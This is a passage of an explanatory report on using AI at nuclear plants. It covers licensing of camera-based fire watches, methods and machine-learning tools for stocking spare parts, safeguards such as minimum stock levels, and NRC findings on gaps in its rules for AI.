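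Cybersecurity rules require plants to protect digital equipment that performs important safety, security or emergency functions. Public models and pictures can help an intruder find images that fool a detector. If the system downloads updates from a shared database, the intruder might also alter the training data, for example to make a gauge reader report the wrong value. Disconnecting the system removes that route, but the model then cannot learn automatically from fires and false alarms at other plants. Engineers can instead bring in new data in batches, after checking them and retesting the model.

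### Licensing routes for a fire watch

The licensing route depends on how many units a plant installs and whether its existing licence conditions still hold. Al Rashdan and colleagues consider plants that follow the NRC's older, prescriptive fire-protection rules. They leave out plants that use the newer risk-based approach because fire modelling might reduce the need for fire watches there so much that automation would be unnecessary.

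The plant would probably not need prior NRC approval to use one mobile unit. As with other changes to a fire watch, it could rely on its own safety evaluation if the change did not impair safe shutdown, and it would keep the record for inspectors.

A plant using many units would need a more rigorous evaluation and probably prior approval. Radio interference could disrupt several units at once, and if they all use the same model, they will share its blind spots. The team do not say how many units count as "many", which matters because EPRI estimates that a reactor typically needs five mobile carts.

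If the change would alter a licence condition or technical specification, the plant would have to request a licence amendment, even for a single unit. The NRC can also exempt a plant from a fire-protection rule in special circumstances if this creates no undue risk.

The gauge reader needs an amendment, but the team describe a way to avoid repeating the whole review at every plant. The NRC could first approve a general report on the technology, known as a topical report, and each plant's application would then cover only local details.

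### Gaps that later work has narrowed

The NRC has become more flexible about common-cause failures since 2021. Its *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, which the commissioners approved in 2023, matches the depth of the analysis to the system's importance for risk and lets applicants use risk-informed methods. In some cases, applicants may be able to show that they do not need a second, different automatic system. This could reduce the work for a low-risk fire watch, but engineers still have to find out whether two models miss the same fires.

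Testing methods have also improved. Sandireddy provides a way to aim for a chosen miss rate, and there are test sets that share no cameras with the training data. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) contains advice for engineers on setting acceptance criteria and on the difficulties of verification, but it does not prescribe one method.

Regulators, plant operators and developers from several countries have since examined how much explanations can contribute, using a mock safety case for an anomaly detector. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports their conclusion that explanations alone were not enough for uses with more serious consequences. They suggested independent checks of the data, strict limits on using a model outside its training conditions, and cross-checks with fixed rules or physics models.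 A vision system could use the first two fairly directly, but it is harder to write a simple rule that confirms whether a picture contains a fire.

Guidance on rare events and safe failure was still missing in September 2025, when *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) presented the NRC staff's progress. Existing AI standards did not readily fill the gaps the agency had identified. Without guidance, applicants and reviewers would find it hard to tell whether an application was complete.

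## Deciding which spare parts to stock at a nuclear plant

Al Rashdan and colleagues suggested storing spare cameras and computers for the life of a vision system, in case the manufacturers stop making them. Plants must also decide whether to stock spares for thousands of pumps, valves and circuit boards. Software can help staff decide which parts to keep and how many, but past demand is a poor guide to future demand, and a wrong choice can leave safety equipment out of service.

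### Why nuclear spares are hard to manage

Warehouse records overstate how many parts a plant uses. Scala, Needy and Rajgopal, in *Decision Making and Tradeoffs in the Management of Spare Parts Inventory*, studied 62 parts whose failure could force a US plant to reduce power or shut down. They traced six years of requests to their work orders and found that real demand was sparse. The warehouse had seemed to issue the parts fairly often, but crews had returned many of them unused. Only 3.7 per cent of real demand came from urgent failures that threatened the plant's output. Most of the rest came from repairs that could wait and from preventive maintenance.

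The plant over-ordered for understandable reasons. It bought parts about 12 weeks before a job, and managers often postponed the job after the parts had shipped. Planners also ordered extras because nobody knew how much work a machine needed until a crew opened it. For a leaking valve, they might order a whole new valve as well as its components. Suppliers would not take back most parts because they had made them only for that plant. A program trained on the raw requests would over-order too.

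Failure rates would be a better guide, but the plant had none for individual parts and only incomplete ones for larger components. Preventive maintenance is part of the reason, because when a crew replaces a part early, nobody learns how long it would have lasted.

Lead times are long because manufacturers build many nuclear parts to order, and some suppliers leave the market. Tannenbaum (2019), of EPRI, reported in *Nuclear supply chain challenges and opportunities* that several suppliers had announced they would end product lines or their nuclear quality-assurance programmes. They usually gave a last date for orders, but some plants missed it because the notice went to the wrong person. Tannenbaum thought plants' stock reductions might be one reason orders were falling. If so, reductions that make sense for each plant could together drive out a supplier and lengthen lead times for all plants.

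Estimates of how much equipment is already obsolete vary. EPRI put the industry average at about 20 per cent of identifiable plant equipment, which can mean nearly 10,000 obsolete items at one plant. Reuters Events' *Solving obsolescence a key part of the puzzle for nuclear life extensions* cites an estimate of 35 per cent from Westinghouse, which sells replacements.

A part for safety-related equipment also needs records showing that it will work in that role, sometimes even during an earthquake. American Nuclear Society's *Westinghouse delivers advanced pluginready power supply solutions that eliminate obsolescence* (2025) lists power supplies in three grades: ordinary commercial, augmented quality, and safety-related with earthquake qualification. Stock software has to treat these as different items, even if they look alike and do the same job. If the original is no longer available, engineers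 can dedicate a commercial product or reverse-engineer the old part, but a plant may not have time for either after a failure.

### How a missing part affects safety

A plant's technical specifications contain limiting conditions for operation, which the federal rule in the eCFR defines as the lowest level of equipment capability or performance required for safe operation. A plant that no longer meets one must shut down the reactor or take whatever remedial action the specifications allow. The NRC wrote its standard conditions to preserve redundancy, so they generally require all the redundant equipment to work. When one of two redundant pumps breaks, the plant can usually keep running for a limited time, often 72 hours, while a crew repairs it.

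Suppose the repair takes two days. If the part is in the warehouse, the crew finishes one day before the three-day limit. If the part takes five days to arrive, the job takes seven days, so the plant has to shut down or ask the NRC for more time.

Palo Verde in Arizona asked the NRC for more repair time in December 2016, after one of the two emergency diesel generators at its third reactor broke apart during a test. The licence allowed ten days with one generator out of service, a limit the plant had earlier proposed raising from 72 hours. Eight days after the failure, the NRC extended the limit to 21 days. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Palo Verde*, the NRC eventually let the reactor run for up to 62 days during the repair. A missing part is not given as the cause in these accounts, but the plant would have faced the same time limit if it had been waiting for one.

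If a plant has two generators, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of failing when needed, taking one out of service raises the chance of having no working generator in an emergency from 0.25 to 5 per cent. If the generator is out for 62 days instead of ten, the plant is exposed to that higher risk for about six times as long. This calculation leaves out any temporary backup.

Shutting down does not always solve the problem, because it may require the equipment that is out of service, as NRC's *Issue 59* notes. In 2019 NRC approved time limits at Palo Verde that depend on calculated risk, according to its *Arizona Public Service Company; Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station* (2020).

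Other breakdowns mainly cost money. In August 2026, steam escaped past a gasket in the turbine system at Point Lepreau in Canada as the plant was restarting after maintenance. The owner reported no risk to staff, the public or the environment. *Lepreau breaks down again, likely to cost about $50M* (Chilibeck, 2026) estimated the cost at about C$1 million a day for 54 days. This wasn't a stockout either, but a plant waiting for a turbine gasket would lose money in the same way.

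In their study of the 62 parts, Scala and colleagues argued that safe operation does not depend on spare parts, because automatic controls would shut down a plant in trouble and the stock only protects revenue. This is fair for the turbine gasket but too strong for a diesel generator or a cooling pump. With one of these out of service, the reactor may run for days with less backup before any limit forces it to stop, and the fuel still needs cooling afterwards.

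### How plants choose critical spares

EPRI's *Plant Support Engineering* (2009) examined the programmes at two US plants, V.C. Summer and Calvert Cliffs. V.C. Summer gave its highest ranking to components whose loss would shut down the reactor or turbine, cut power by more than 10 per cent, disable a risk-significant function, or start a time limit of 72 hours or less. It treated the spares it stocked for these components as critical. Constellation, which ran Calvert Cliffs, included parts expected to fail as rarely as once in 10 to 20 years.

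Neither plant appeared to use a standard formula to decide how many spares to keep. Experienced staff set the quantities, partly because the formulas in purchasing software usually assume the steadier demand of a factory. Stocking cautiously can be expensive. A manager at one utility said a critical-spares programme without controls on growth had added almost $10 million to the inventory in little more than a year.

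EPRI compares a spare to an insurance policy, which costs money even if the owner never makes a claim. However, a spare protects the plant only if it works. Several parts failed Constellation's new delivery inspections, so some spares on the shelf may not be safe to install.

### Turning staff judgements into importance scores

Scala, Rajgopal and Needy (2013), in *Managing Nuclear Spare Parts Inventories*, tried to make decisions about which parts to stock more systematic at one nuclear plant owned by a large US company. They first listed what affected the need for a part. After several rounds of discussion, five staff members agreed on 34 influences in seven groups, such as part failure, vendor availability and cost consequences.

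The team then asked 25 experts from several plants to compare the influences in pairs, using a method called the Analytic Hierarchy Process. If an expert considers A twice as important as B, and B three times as important as C, then A should be six times as important as C, and the method gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the expert instead says A is only twice as important as C, the answers are inconsistent. The method's inventor recommends an inconsistency score of no more than 0.10. The team accepted scores up to 0.20, and some answers still exceeded that limit.

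The experts also disagreed with one another. Five experts judged each group of influences, and most of the comparisons failed a statistical test of whether the answers were close enough to average. Only those about cost consequences passed. Averaging can hide such disagreement. If one expert thinks A is four times as important as B and another thinks B is four times as important as A, their geometric mean is

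√(4 × 1/4) = 1

This would mean that A and B are equally important, which neither expert believes.

Most of the experts would not change their answers, so the team gave each expert a different weight in the average. They calculated the weights with principal components analysis, which finds the main pattern of variation in the answers. This method tends to give more weight to experts whose answers vary more, but those experts are not necessarily right more often.

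Next, the team converted the plant's records for each part to a scale from 1 to 5. A part that appeared on no preventive-maintenance work orders scored 1 for that influence, while one that appeared on 71 or more scored 5. The overall score is a weighted sum:

*s* = Σ_k *p*_k Σ_i *p*_ki *d*_ki

Here *d*_ki is the part's value for influence *i* in group *k*, *p*_ki is the weight of that influence within its group, and *p*_k is the group's weight.

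A weighted sum lets frequent use make up for minor consequences. Suppose consequences have a weight of 0.3 and all other factors together have a weight of 0.7. A part that scores 5 for consequences and 1 for everything else gets 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2, while a part that scores 3 on everything gets 3. The rarely used part ranks lower, even though its absence could shut down the plant. A separate rule for parts covered by a licence time limit would prevent this.

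### From scores to stock levels

Scala and colleagues scored 200 parts, divided them into three groups by importance and used K-means clustering to check the divisions. The most important group had 21 parts, the middle group 38 and the least important 141.

They then asked what would have happened over 2,618 past days, or just over seven years, at different levels of stock. For each part, they calculated the typical quantity that a job used and multiplied it by a number *b* to get the quantity on the shelf. Whenever a job used some, the simulated plant ordered the same number again. This is a base-stock policy. The team tried values of *b* from 0 to 50 and counted the days of delayed work. These are some of the results for the middle group:

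| Stock, as a multiple of typical use (*b*) | Cost of stock | Days delayed per part per month, no licence time limit | Days delayed per part per month, licence time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 2.673 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | $42,000 | 1.309 | 0.013 |
| 3.5 | $243,000 | 0.186 | 0.013 |
| 8.5 | $567,000 | 0.163 | 0.013 |
| 11 | $727,000 | 0.055 | 0 |
| 22.5 | $1,481,000 | 0 | 0 |

A small stock prevented most delays to work under a time limit, but raising *b* from 0.5 to 8.5 cost another $525,000 and prevented no more of them. The remaining delays probably came from one or a few unusually large requests. Because *b* applies to the whole group, raising it enough to cover those requests would also increase the stock of every other part in the group. Setting a higher stock level only for the parts that caused the delays would be cheaper.

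The team left the final choice to managers. They estimated that each day of delay under a time limit would cost roughly $500,000 to $1 million, so paying for the larger stock could still make sense. The plant did not track the cost of other delays, which made it harder to decide how many to accept.

### What the 18 per cent estimate means

Managers at the plant estimated that the method would reduce the inventory of nuclear spares by 18 per cent. Scala and colleagues give no calculation for this figure and do not say whether it refers to the value of the stock or the number of items. The managers knew the plant well, but nobody had yet reduced the stock and measured the result. The estimate also does not include how many more stockouts the smaller inventory would cause.

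Staff checked the list of influences, and the simulation used real demand. However, the team chose and judged the stock levels using the same seven years of data, which is like testing a model on its training data. A fairer test would choose the levels from the first five years and count delays in the last two, though two years might contain very few urgent failures.

The history also leaves out failures that could have happened but did not. A part that fails on average once in 20 years has about a 70 per cent chance of no failures in 2,618 days. If it did not fail and the plant never used it for anything else, there is no typical quantity for *b* to multiply, so no value of *b* will lead the plant to stock one. Constellation's programme aimed to cover such parts.

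### A basic formula for rare demand

Scala and colleagues avoided probability formulas because demand was too sparse to reveal a reliable pattern. A formula still has the advantage that staff can see its assumptions and apply it to a part the plant has never used. The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. If failures occur at a rate *λ* per year and a new part takes *L* years to arrive, the expected number of failures in a lead time is *μ* = *λL*. With *S* spares on the shelf at the start, the chance of needing more than *S* before a new one arrives is

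P(stockout) = 1 − Σ_{n=0}^{S} e^(−*μ*) *μ*ⁿ / *n*!

Take four identical pumps whose seals each fail once in 20 years on average. Together they need 0.2 seals a year. With a lead time of 18 months, *μ* = 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, and one spare leaves a stockout chance of

1 − e^(−0.3) × (1 + 0.3) ≈ 0.037

or about 4 per cent. If the lead time rises to three years, *μ* doubles to 0.6 and the chance more than triples, to about 12 per cent.

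| Spares at the start | Stockout chance, 18-month lead time | Stockout chance, three-year lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 45% |
| 1 | 4% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2% |

A plant that set its stock when the lead time was 18 months would need a second spare to stay below 4 per cent after the lead time increased. Software that still uses the old lead time will therefore recommend too little stock, even if its demand estimate is perfect.

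The 4 per cent figure can also be too reassuring. It is the chance of two or more failures in a given 18-month period. When a seal fails, the chance that no spare is in stock is much higher, at 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 per cent, because any other failure in the previous 18 months would have used the only spare and its replacement would not yet have arrived.

Real failures may also come in clusters. The two Cooper fans failed 15 days apart. If failures were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of a second failure so soon after the first would be below 1 per cent. Parts of the same age or from the same faulty batch can fail together, so a plant should treat the formula's answer as optimistic for them. It should also count how many parts each repair needs, since a stock of three seals is not enough for a repair that takes four.

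### Why ten years without demand does not justify zero stock

An inventory program may flag a part as surplus because nobody has used it for ten years. But a part with a failure rate *λ* has a chance of e^(−10*λ*) of going ten years without a failure. Using the same 95 per cent confidence as in the fire tests, the highest rate still consistent with that record is

e^(−10*λ*) = 0.05, so *λ* ≈ 0.30 per year

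This is higher than the rate in the pump-seal example. At 0.3 failures a year and an 18-month lead time, a plant with no spare would have a 36 per cent chance of needing one before it could get one. The true rate may be far lower, but ten years without a failure are not enough to establish that.

Whether to keep the part depends largely on what its absence would cost. Suppose storing it costs $10,000 a year, including the money tied up, and a failure without a spare would shut down the plant for four days at $500,000 a day. The spare pays for itself if the failure rate is above

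$10,000 / $2,000,000 = 0.005 per year

or once in 200 years. If a missing part would only delay a routine job, at a cost of $5,000, the spare pays for itself only above two failures a year. The same record of zero use can therefore justify keeping one part and selling another. For safety equipment, the plant also has to consider the added risk while the equipment is out of service, which these dollar figures leave out.

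Plants can estimate failure rates more precisely by combining their records. If 20 plants used the same part in similar conditions for ten years without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate falls from 0.3 to 0.015 failures a year at each plant. Tannenbaum described both the databases plants use to share information about available stock and early work at EPRI on how often plants use the parts they order just in case. Sharing a spare also costs each plant less, but the part has to arrive before the time limit runs out.

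Deleting a part from the stock list can be hard to reverse if its maker has stopped producing it. At V.C. Summer, removing a critical spare required a manager's approval, and staff checked whether the part was obsolete and consulted maintenance. A plant that uses software to find surplus stock could keep these checks and prevent the program from lowering the minimum stock of any part needed to meet a time limit in the plant's licence. Machine-learning forecasts of demand need the same safeguards because they are also based on records that may contain no examples of the most serious failures.

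## Forecasting demand and ordering parts with machine learning

A plant can use machine learning to forecast how many of each part it will need, or to decide directly when to order one. Higdon and Gangadharan (2025) took the forecasting approach in *Smart Stock*, which came from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They studied 40,687 spare parts and other materials in nine business units of one of the world's largest oil and gas companies. The company wanted to hold less stock without running out more often.

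### Four patterns of demand

The MIT team added up the demand for each material by month, then sorted the materials by two measures. Intermittence, *p*, is the average number of months from one month with demand to the next. Variability, CV², compares the spread of the quantities with their average:

CV² = (*σ* / *μ*)²

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the quantity in months with any demand. Suppose crews use a certain seal in six months out of 24, so *p* is about 4. If they take two seals each time, CV² is 0. If they take one seal in five of those months and seven in the sixth, the mean is still 2, but the variance is 5 and CV² is 5/4, or 1.25.

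The team used cut-offs of 1.32 for *p* and 1.0 for CV² to sort demand into four classes. Smooth demand is frequent and steady in size, while erratic demand is frequent but varies in size. Intermittent demand is infrequent but steady in size, like the seal that crews always take in pairs. Lumpy demand is infrequent and varies in size, which makes it the hardest to plan for.

Only 1,596 materials, or 4 per cent, had enough data for the forecasting models. The team trained seven models on demand from 2022 and 2023, then tested them on the first 11 months of 2024. One of the two best, AutoARIMA, predicts demand from earlier demand and earlier forecasting errors, and automatically chooses how many months of each to use. The other, the Syntetos–Boylan approximation (SBA), corrects a method that Croston published in 1972. Croston's method estimates the usual quantity *z* and the usual interval *p*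 separately, then divides one by the other. Its forecasts tend to be too high, so SBA reduces them slightly:

monthly forecast = (1 − *α*/2) × *z*/*p*

The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the estimates respond to new data. For a seal with *z* = 2, *p* = 4 and *α* = 0.1, the forecast is 0.475 seals a month.

| Class | Materials | Best model | Runner-up | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
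| Smooth | 426 | SBA, 3.17 | Croston, 3.45 | 5.57 |
| Erratic | 270 | SBA, 2.89 | AutoARIMA, 2.94 | 4.99 |
| Intermittent | 667 | AutoARIMA, 3.36 | SBA, 3.62 | 4.22 |
| Lumpy | 233 | AutoARIMA, 2.94 | SBA, 3.30 | 4.39 |

These scores are almost certainly average ranks, where 1 is best and 7 is worst, although Higdon and Gangadharan describe them as mean absolute errors. The seven scores in each class add up to almost exactly 28, the sum of the ranks from 1 to 7. The scores therefore don't measure how many parts the forecasts were wrong by. The contest was close, with the winners leading by 0.05 to 0.36 of a rank and coming only about third on average.

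The best-performing models are also long-established statistical methods. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and is the most typical machine-learning model of the seven, ranked last in three classes and second to last in the fourth. One likely reason is that the team fitted each model to one material at a time, so LightGBM was trained on at most 24 monthly values each time.

### From a forecast to a 27 per cent saving

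To turn a forecast into a stock level, the team added a safety stock to the demand expected during the lead time:

safety stock = *k* × RMSE × √(lead time)

RMSE, the root mean squared error, measures how far the forecasts typically missed, with extra weight on large misses. The team used *k* = 1.96 for a 95 per cent service level. If errors follow a normal distribution, that value leaves a 2.5 per cent chance that demand exceeds the stock, rather than 5 per cent, so it is slightly cautious. For materials with too little data to forecast, the team based the stock on average consumption over three months.

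The team calculated that these rules could cut the value of the company's inventory by nearly 27 per cent. The new stock levels were lower for 58 per cent of parts, higher for 20 per cent and unchanged for 22 per cent. But the 95 per cent was a target entered into the formula, and the team did not replay past demand against the new stock levels to count the stockouts.

The method of sorting demand would work equally well at a nuclear plant, but the plant probably would not achieve the same saving. Scala and colleagues found real demand for nuclear parts to be sparse, so most of them would probably fall among the 96 per cent of materials that the models could not handle. The MIT team also assumed a lead time of one month for everything. For a part with an average demand of two a month and an RMSE of 3, the formula gives a recommended quantity of 2 + 1.96 × 3, or about eight parts, with a one-month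 lead time, and 36 + 1.96 × 3 × √18, or about 61, with an 18-month lead time.

The team also listed parts that had not moved in over five years for possible sale. This rule would be risky for a nuclear plant, which may urgently need spares it rarely uses.

### A program that orders its own spares

A forecast based on past demand does not account for the machine's condition. In *Explainable, Deep Reinforcement Learning–Based Decision Making for Operations and Maintenance* (*Nuclear Technology*, 2024), Spangler, Raeisinezhad and Cole combined condition monitoring, maintenance and spare parts in one program. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions in a simulation and learns which earn the highest total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions.

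Spangler and Cole (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Decision Making*, describe an earlier version in more detail. The simulation contained one component whose health fell randomly from about 1 to 0, at which point it failed. The plant refuelled every 18 months, and a new component took five months to arrive. Each month the agent received the state, which consisted of five numbers:

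- the component's health
- the months until the next refuelling outage
- the number of spares in stock
- a 1 or 0 to show whether any spare was available
- the months until a spare already on order would arrive.

The agent then chose one of six actions. It could do nothing, repair the component or replace it, and in each case either order a spare or not. It could replace the component only if a spare was in stock.

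The reward was a cost with a minus sign. In slides on the work, Spangler and Cole give the prices as 1 for storage, 5 for a repair, 15 for a replacement and 100 for an unplanned shutdown. The agent tried to maximise

*G* = Σ *γ*^*t* *r*ₜ

where *r*ₜ is the reward *t* months ahead and *γ* = 0.999. A cost 60 years away therefore counts for about half as much as the same cost today.

A second network, the critic, estimated the total future reward *V* from each state. After each action, training compared the result with that estimate:

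advantage = *r* + *γV*(new state) − *V*(old state)

Suppose the critic predicts a total of −40, and the agent makes a repair that costs 5 and leads to a state worth −30. The advantage is −5 − 29.97 + 40, or about +5, so training makes a repair more likely in similar states. Training used more than 50,000 runs of 200 months each, or over 800,000 years of simulated operation. No plant has records on that scale, so the results depend heavily on how well the simulation matches real wear.

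### What the 53 per cent saving compares

The agent cut the expected cost over 60 years by 53 per cent compared with the best of five fixed schedules. These schedules called for replacing the component every three, four, five, six or seven outages and ordering the spare five months before each replacement.

None of the schedules used the component's health, so the comparison combines the benefit of condition monitoring with that of reinforcement learning. A fairer baseline would be a simple rule such as "order a spare when health falls below 0.4, then replace the component at the next outage". If that rule saved 50 per cent, the neural network would add very little, and engineers could check the rule far more easily.

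Spangler and Cole also added random noise to the health readings. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised costs by no more than 5 per cent. A standard deviation of about 0.3 raised them by almost 35 per cent, which would reduce the saving from 53 to about 37 per cent. This is a good result for noisy sensors, but the noise averaged zero, so the test did not cover a drifting sensor that always makes the component look healthier than it is.

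In *Advanced Online Monitoring and Diagnostic Technologies for Nuclear Plant Management*, Cole (2022) presented an 11-input version for a circulating-water pump. One input was the pump's "virtual age", which reflects that a repaired pump is usually better than before the repair but not as good as new. The prices included $3,127 for forgone revenue and $500,000 for a replacement.

### Explaining an order to the operator

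The 2024 study used Shapley values, the method behind one of the explanation panels at Salem, to show operators how much each input contributed to a decision. The timing of the explanation matters as much as the method. Cole (2023) pointed out in *Advanced Online Monitoring and Diagnostic Technologies for Nuclear Plant Management* that the agent has in effect decided to replace the component when it orders the spare. The replacement then depends on whether the spare is in stock.

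The evidence about a component's health matters most when the agent orders the spare, months before the replacement. An operator who asks for an explanation only on the day of the replacement may therefore learn little more than that the spare has arrived. A plant that wants a person to check the decision should schedule the check for when the agent places the order, while cancelling is still cheap.

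### Little sign of use at nuclear plants

There is little public evidence that nuclear plants used such programs to set stock levels in 2025 or 2026. ScottMadden's *AI in Nuclear Operations* covers more than 60 uses of AI at over ten US nuclear operators, based partly on a survey completed in February 2026. About 60 per cent of the deployments were in active use without any measured operating benefit. The uses listed include document search, outage planning and equipment reliability, but not stock optimisation. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) likewise describes the AI tool NIVA as a way to search documents.

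Vendors offer more ambitious products. The American Nuclear Society's *Supercharging the Nuclear Industry with Westinghouse AI* (2025) reports Westinghouse's claim that its bertha system can compare an obsolete part with a possible replacement and suggest inventory changes. Fenwick (2026), in *Power Plant Spare Parts Inventory & MRO Management with AI*, claims that power plants using iFactory's software had 45 per cent fewer outage extensions caused by stockouts within a year. The article is marketing material for power plants in general. A fall from 11 extensions to six, for example, would be a reduction of about 45 per cent but could easily be chance, so a buyer should ask for the counts and for a comparison with similar plants that did not use the software.

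### How an optimiser can go wrong

Mean absolute error can favour models that forecast no demand. Suppose a plant uses one valve in 24 months. A model that always forecasts zero is wrong by one valve in one month, so its error is 1/24, or 0.042. A model that correctly forecasts the average, 1/24 of a valve a month, has an error of 0.080, almost twice as large. The same happens whenever a part has no demand in more than half of all months. The MIT team ranked models by this error, which may have favoured low forecasts for the intermittent and lumpy classes. Their use of RMSE to set the safety stock helps, but for this valve the formula gives about 0.4 of a part, and rounding down would leave no safety stock.

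Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness if the reward function penalises stockouts too lightly. If storage costs 1 a month and a shutdown costs 100, keeping a spare for sudden failures lowers the total cost only if they occur more than once in 100 months. For a part that fails without warning once in 20 years, the lowest-cost policy is to keep no spare. If each shutdown cost 1,000, the policy would be to keep one.

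A reward based only on money also leaves out the added risk to the plant while a standby safety pump is out of service.

Training data can also overstate demand. Higdon and Gangadharan counted parts issued from the warehouse as demand, but nuclear crews return many parts unused. These returns do not always leave a usable record. For *Nuclear Outage Material Management* (2019), the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) Office of the Inspector General sampled 41 returns made after TVA refuelling outages. Four had none of the required paperwork, and the other 37 had only tickets that left out some of the information needed to decide what to do with the part.

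They also found finished jobs that still had parts reserved. A program that subtracts reservations from stock would order more of a part that is already on the shelf. LMI, a consultancy that tested machine-learning forecasts for the US Defense Logistics Agency, describes a related problem in military supply, where several levels of warehouses make it hard to see how much the end users consume.

TVA seems to have made few costly mistakes in declaring parts surplus. Of 2,233 outage items it declared surplus, it bought 94 again within three years, for a total of $7,655. However, three years is too short a period to reveal much about parts that rarely fail.

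Duplicate catalogue entries can lead a plant to stock too few or too many of a part. Suppose a plant uses a seal once in five years, but the catalogue lists it under two numbers, each with half the demand. A rule that drops parts used less than once in five years would remove both entries, while a rule that keeps at least one of each listed part would result in two seals when one might be enough.

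Merging inventory entries automatically could combine a safety-related part with a similar one that is not safety-related. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Reliability of Inventory Data in Maximo* (2019) reports 522 nuclear-site records in which the item's description did not match its safety class. Those are few among 914,056 records, but a program that used the wrong field could recommend an unsuitable part.

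Finally, errors in predicting failures can make orders late or unnecessary. Suppose a part takes five months to arrive and the prediction of a pump's remaining life has a standard error of two months. If staff order when the predicted life is five months, the pump will fail before the part arrives about half the time. If they order at nine months, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. But if the model also overestimates every pump's life by two months, the chance rises to 16 per cent. If only 9 per cent of a detector's alarms are real, ordering a part for every alarm would mean buying about 11 parts for each real fault.

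### Safeguards that match the part

The simplest protection is a minimum that the optimiser cannot lower. The plant sets the stock level to

*S* = max(*S*_min, *S*_model)

so the program can add to the minimum but never go below it. Engineers would set *S*_min from the equipment's safety role and the licence's time limits. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the software can block any action that would leave the number of spares in stock and on order below the minimum. This works even if the reward is wrong.

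ScottMadden advises matching controls to the consequences of an error. For spare parts, a plant could divide decisions like this:

| Part | What the program may do alone | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Common parts for equipment with no safety role | Change stock levels and order within a spending limit | A regular check of a sample of orders |
| Parts whose absence could reduce power | Recommend orders and stock levels | A planner's approval for any reduction |
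| Parts for safety-related or risk-significant equipment | Recommend orders and stock levels | An engineer's approval for reductions, substitutes and merged catalogue entries |

Plants should also limit the number of changes that people have to approve. Higdon and Gangadharan cite research in which managers' changes to forecasts improved accuracy overall, but changes of less than 10 per cent were not worth making. An engineer who has to approve hundreds of tiny changes will probably pay less attention to the one that removes the last spare for a cooling pump.

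Before relying on the program, the plant should test it on past shortages. For each one, staff give it only the data that existed at the time and check whether following its recommendations would have put the part in stock. They also need to count the new shortages that its lower stock levels would have caused. Because the history contains few serious failures, they should add hypothetical ones, such as the failure of each pump covered by a licence time limit, and check whether the crew could get the parts before the limit runs out.

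A change in lead time should trigger a review. Spangler and Cole's agent learned with a fixed five-month lead time, and its inputs show the remaining wait only after it has placed an order. If the supplier's lead time rose to 12 months, the agent might still order five months before an outage, and the part would arrive seven months after the outage began.

The stock database may not show the change either. TVA's Maximo system has a field for lead time, but the 2019 evaluation checked only whether entries were valid, so an outdated lead time could pass that check. Someone therefore has to pass on suppliers' notices and update the field. TVA Office of the Inspector General's *TVA Nuclear Obsolete Equipment* found that TVA was not dealing with some obsolete equipment early enough. When a manufacturer announces a last date for orders, the plant may have to buy enough parts for the rest of its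 operating life. An agent trained to order one spare at a time will not have made such a purchase in training.

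## What regulators require before a plant may rely on such a tool

A plant can generally let software recommend how many seals to stock without asking its regulator, because no rule sets the number. It needs much stronger evidence when a tool takes over a task that the licence requires, such as a fire watch or a scheduled instrument check. The NRC has reviewed its rules to find where they do not fit AI. In 2021 it accepted an automated method for deciding when safety instruments need calibration, and that decision gives some idea of the evidence it expects.

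### Gaps in the American rules

The NRC began the search in June 2023 and published the results in October 2024. Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a research contractor, examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe methods that NRC staff accept for meeting the regulations.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, SwRI began with the guides because they are often more detailed than the regulations. For each guide, it asked whether a plant could use AI for anything the guide covers, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether the guide adequately explained how to evaluate the AI. SwRI then looked for conflicts in the regulations.

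It found potential gaps in 71 guides, at most about 14 per cent of the total, and sorted them into eight groups. The table adds examples from the three kinds of tool where they fit.

| Group | Potential gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person does the task | A camera replaces a fire watch |
| Special computations | Guides say too little about judging a learned model's calculations | A model predicts a pump's remaining life |
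| Testing before operation | Test programmes may leave out AI malfunctions and cybersecurity | A plant installs a new fire detector |
| Control-room habitability | Guides protect people, but a fully autonomous plant might only need to protect equipment | None |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people do the checks | An anomaly detector replaces a scheduled pump test |
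| Safety-related software | Guides apply to AI but may need additions | Any of the tools in a safety-related role |
| Radiation safety support | Guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals | None |
| Training and human factors | Operators may need different training or a switch to take over from the AI | Staff take over when a camera fails |

Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting accounts for the most guides. It is also where an anomaly detector is most likely to replace human work.

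SwRI found few regulations that conflict with the use of AI. Most regulations require an action without saying that a person must perform it, and they usually don't prescribe a calculation method. The exceptions are models of emergency core cooling and of fracture toughness (a material's resistance to cracking), which must be based on physics, but none of the three tools does either calculation.

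The NRC concluded that its framework is generally sufficient, though more guidance could help in some areas. A plant may therefore be able to use a neural network under the existing rules, but the NRC's conclusion does not establish how to prove that the network is good enough. For example, a fire-detector developer still has no official figure for how many staged fires to test.

SwRI recommended new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing of computations and predictions. It also suggested a pilot programme and a study of other agencies' work. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* names the US regulators of medicines and aviation as possible examples to follow.

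Under the advice on fail-safe design, a system should detect inputs that differ greatly from its training data, detect abnormal outputs, and keep errors from spreading. VIPER, the diagnosis program at Salem, already warns of unfamiliar inputs, but it gave this warning for easy and hard cases alike. A plant therefore needs to test the warning as well as the model.

### Five levels of autonomy

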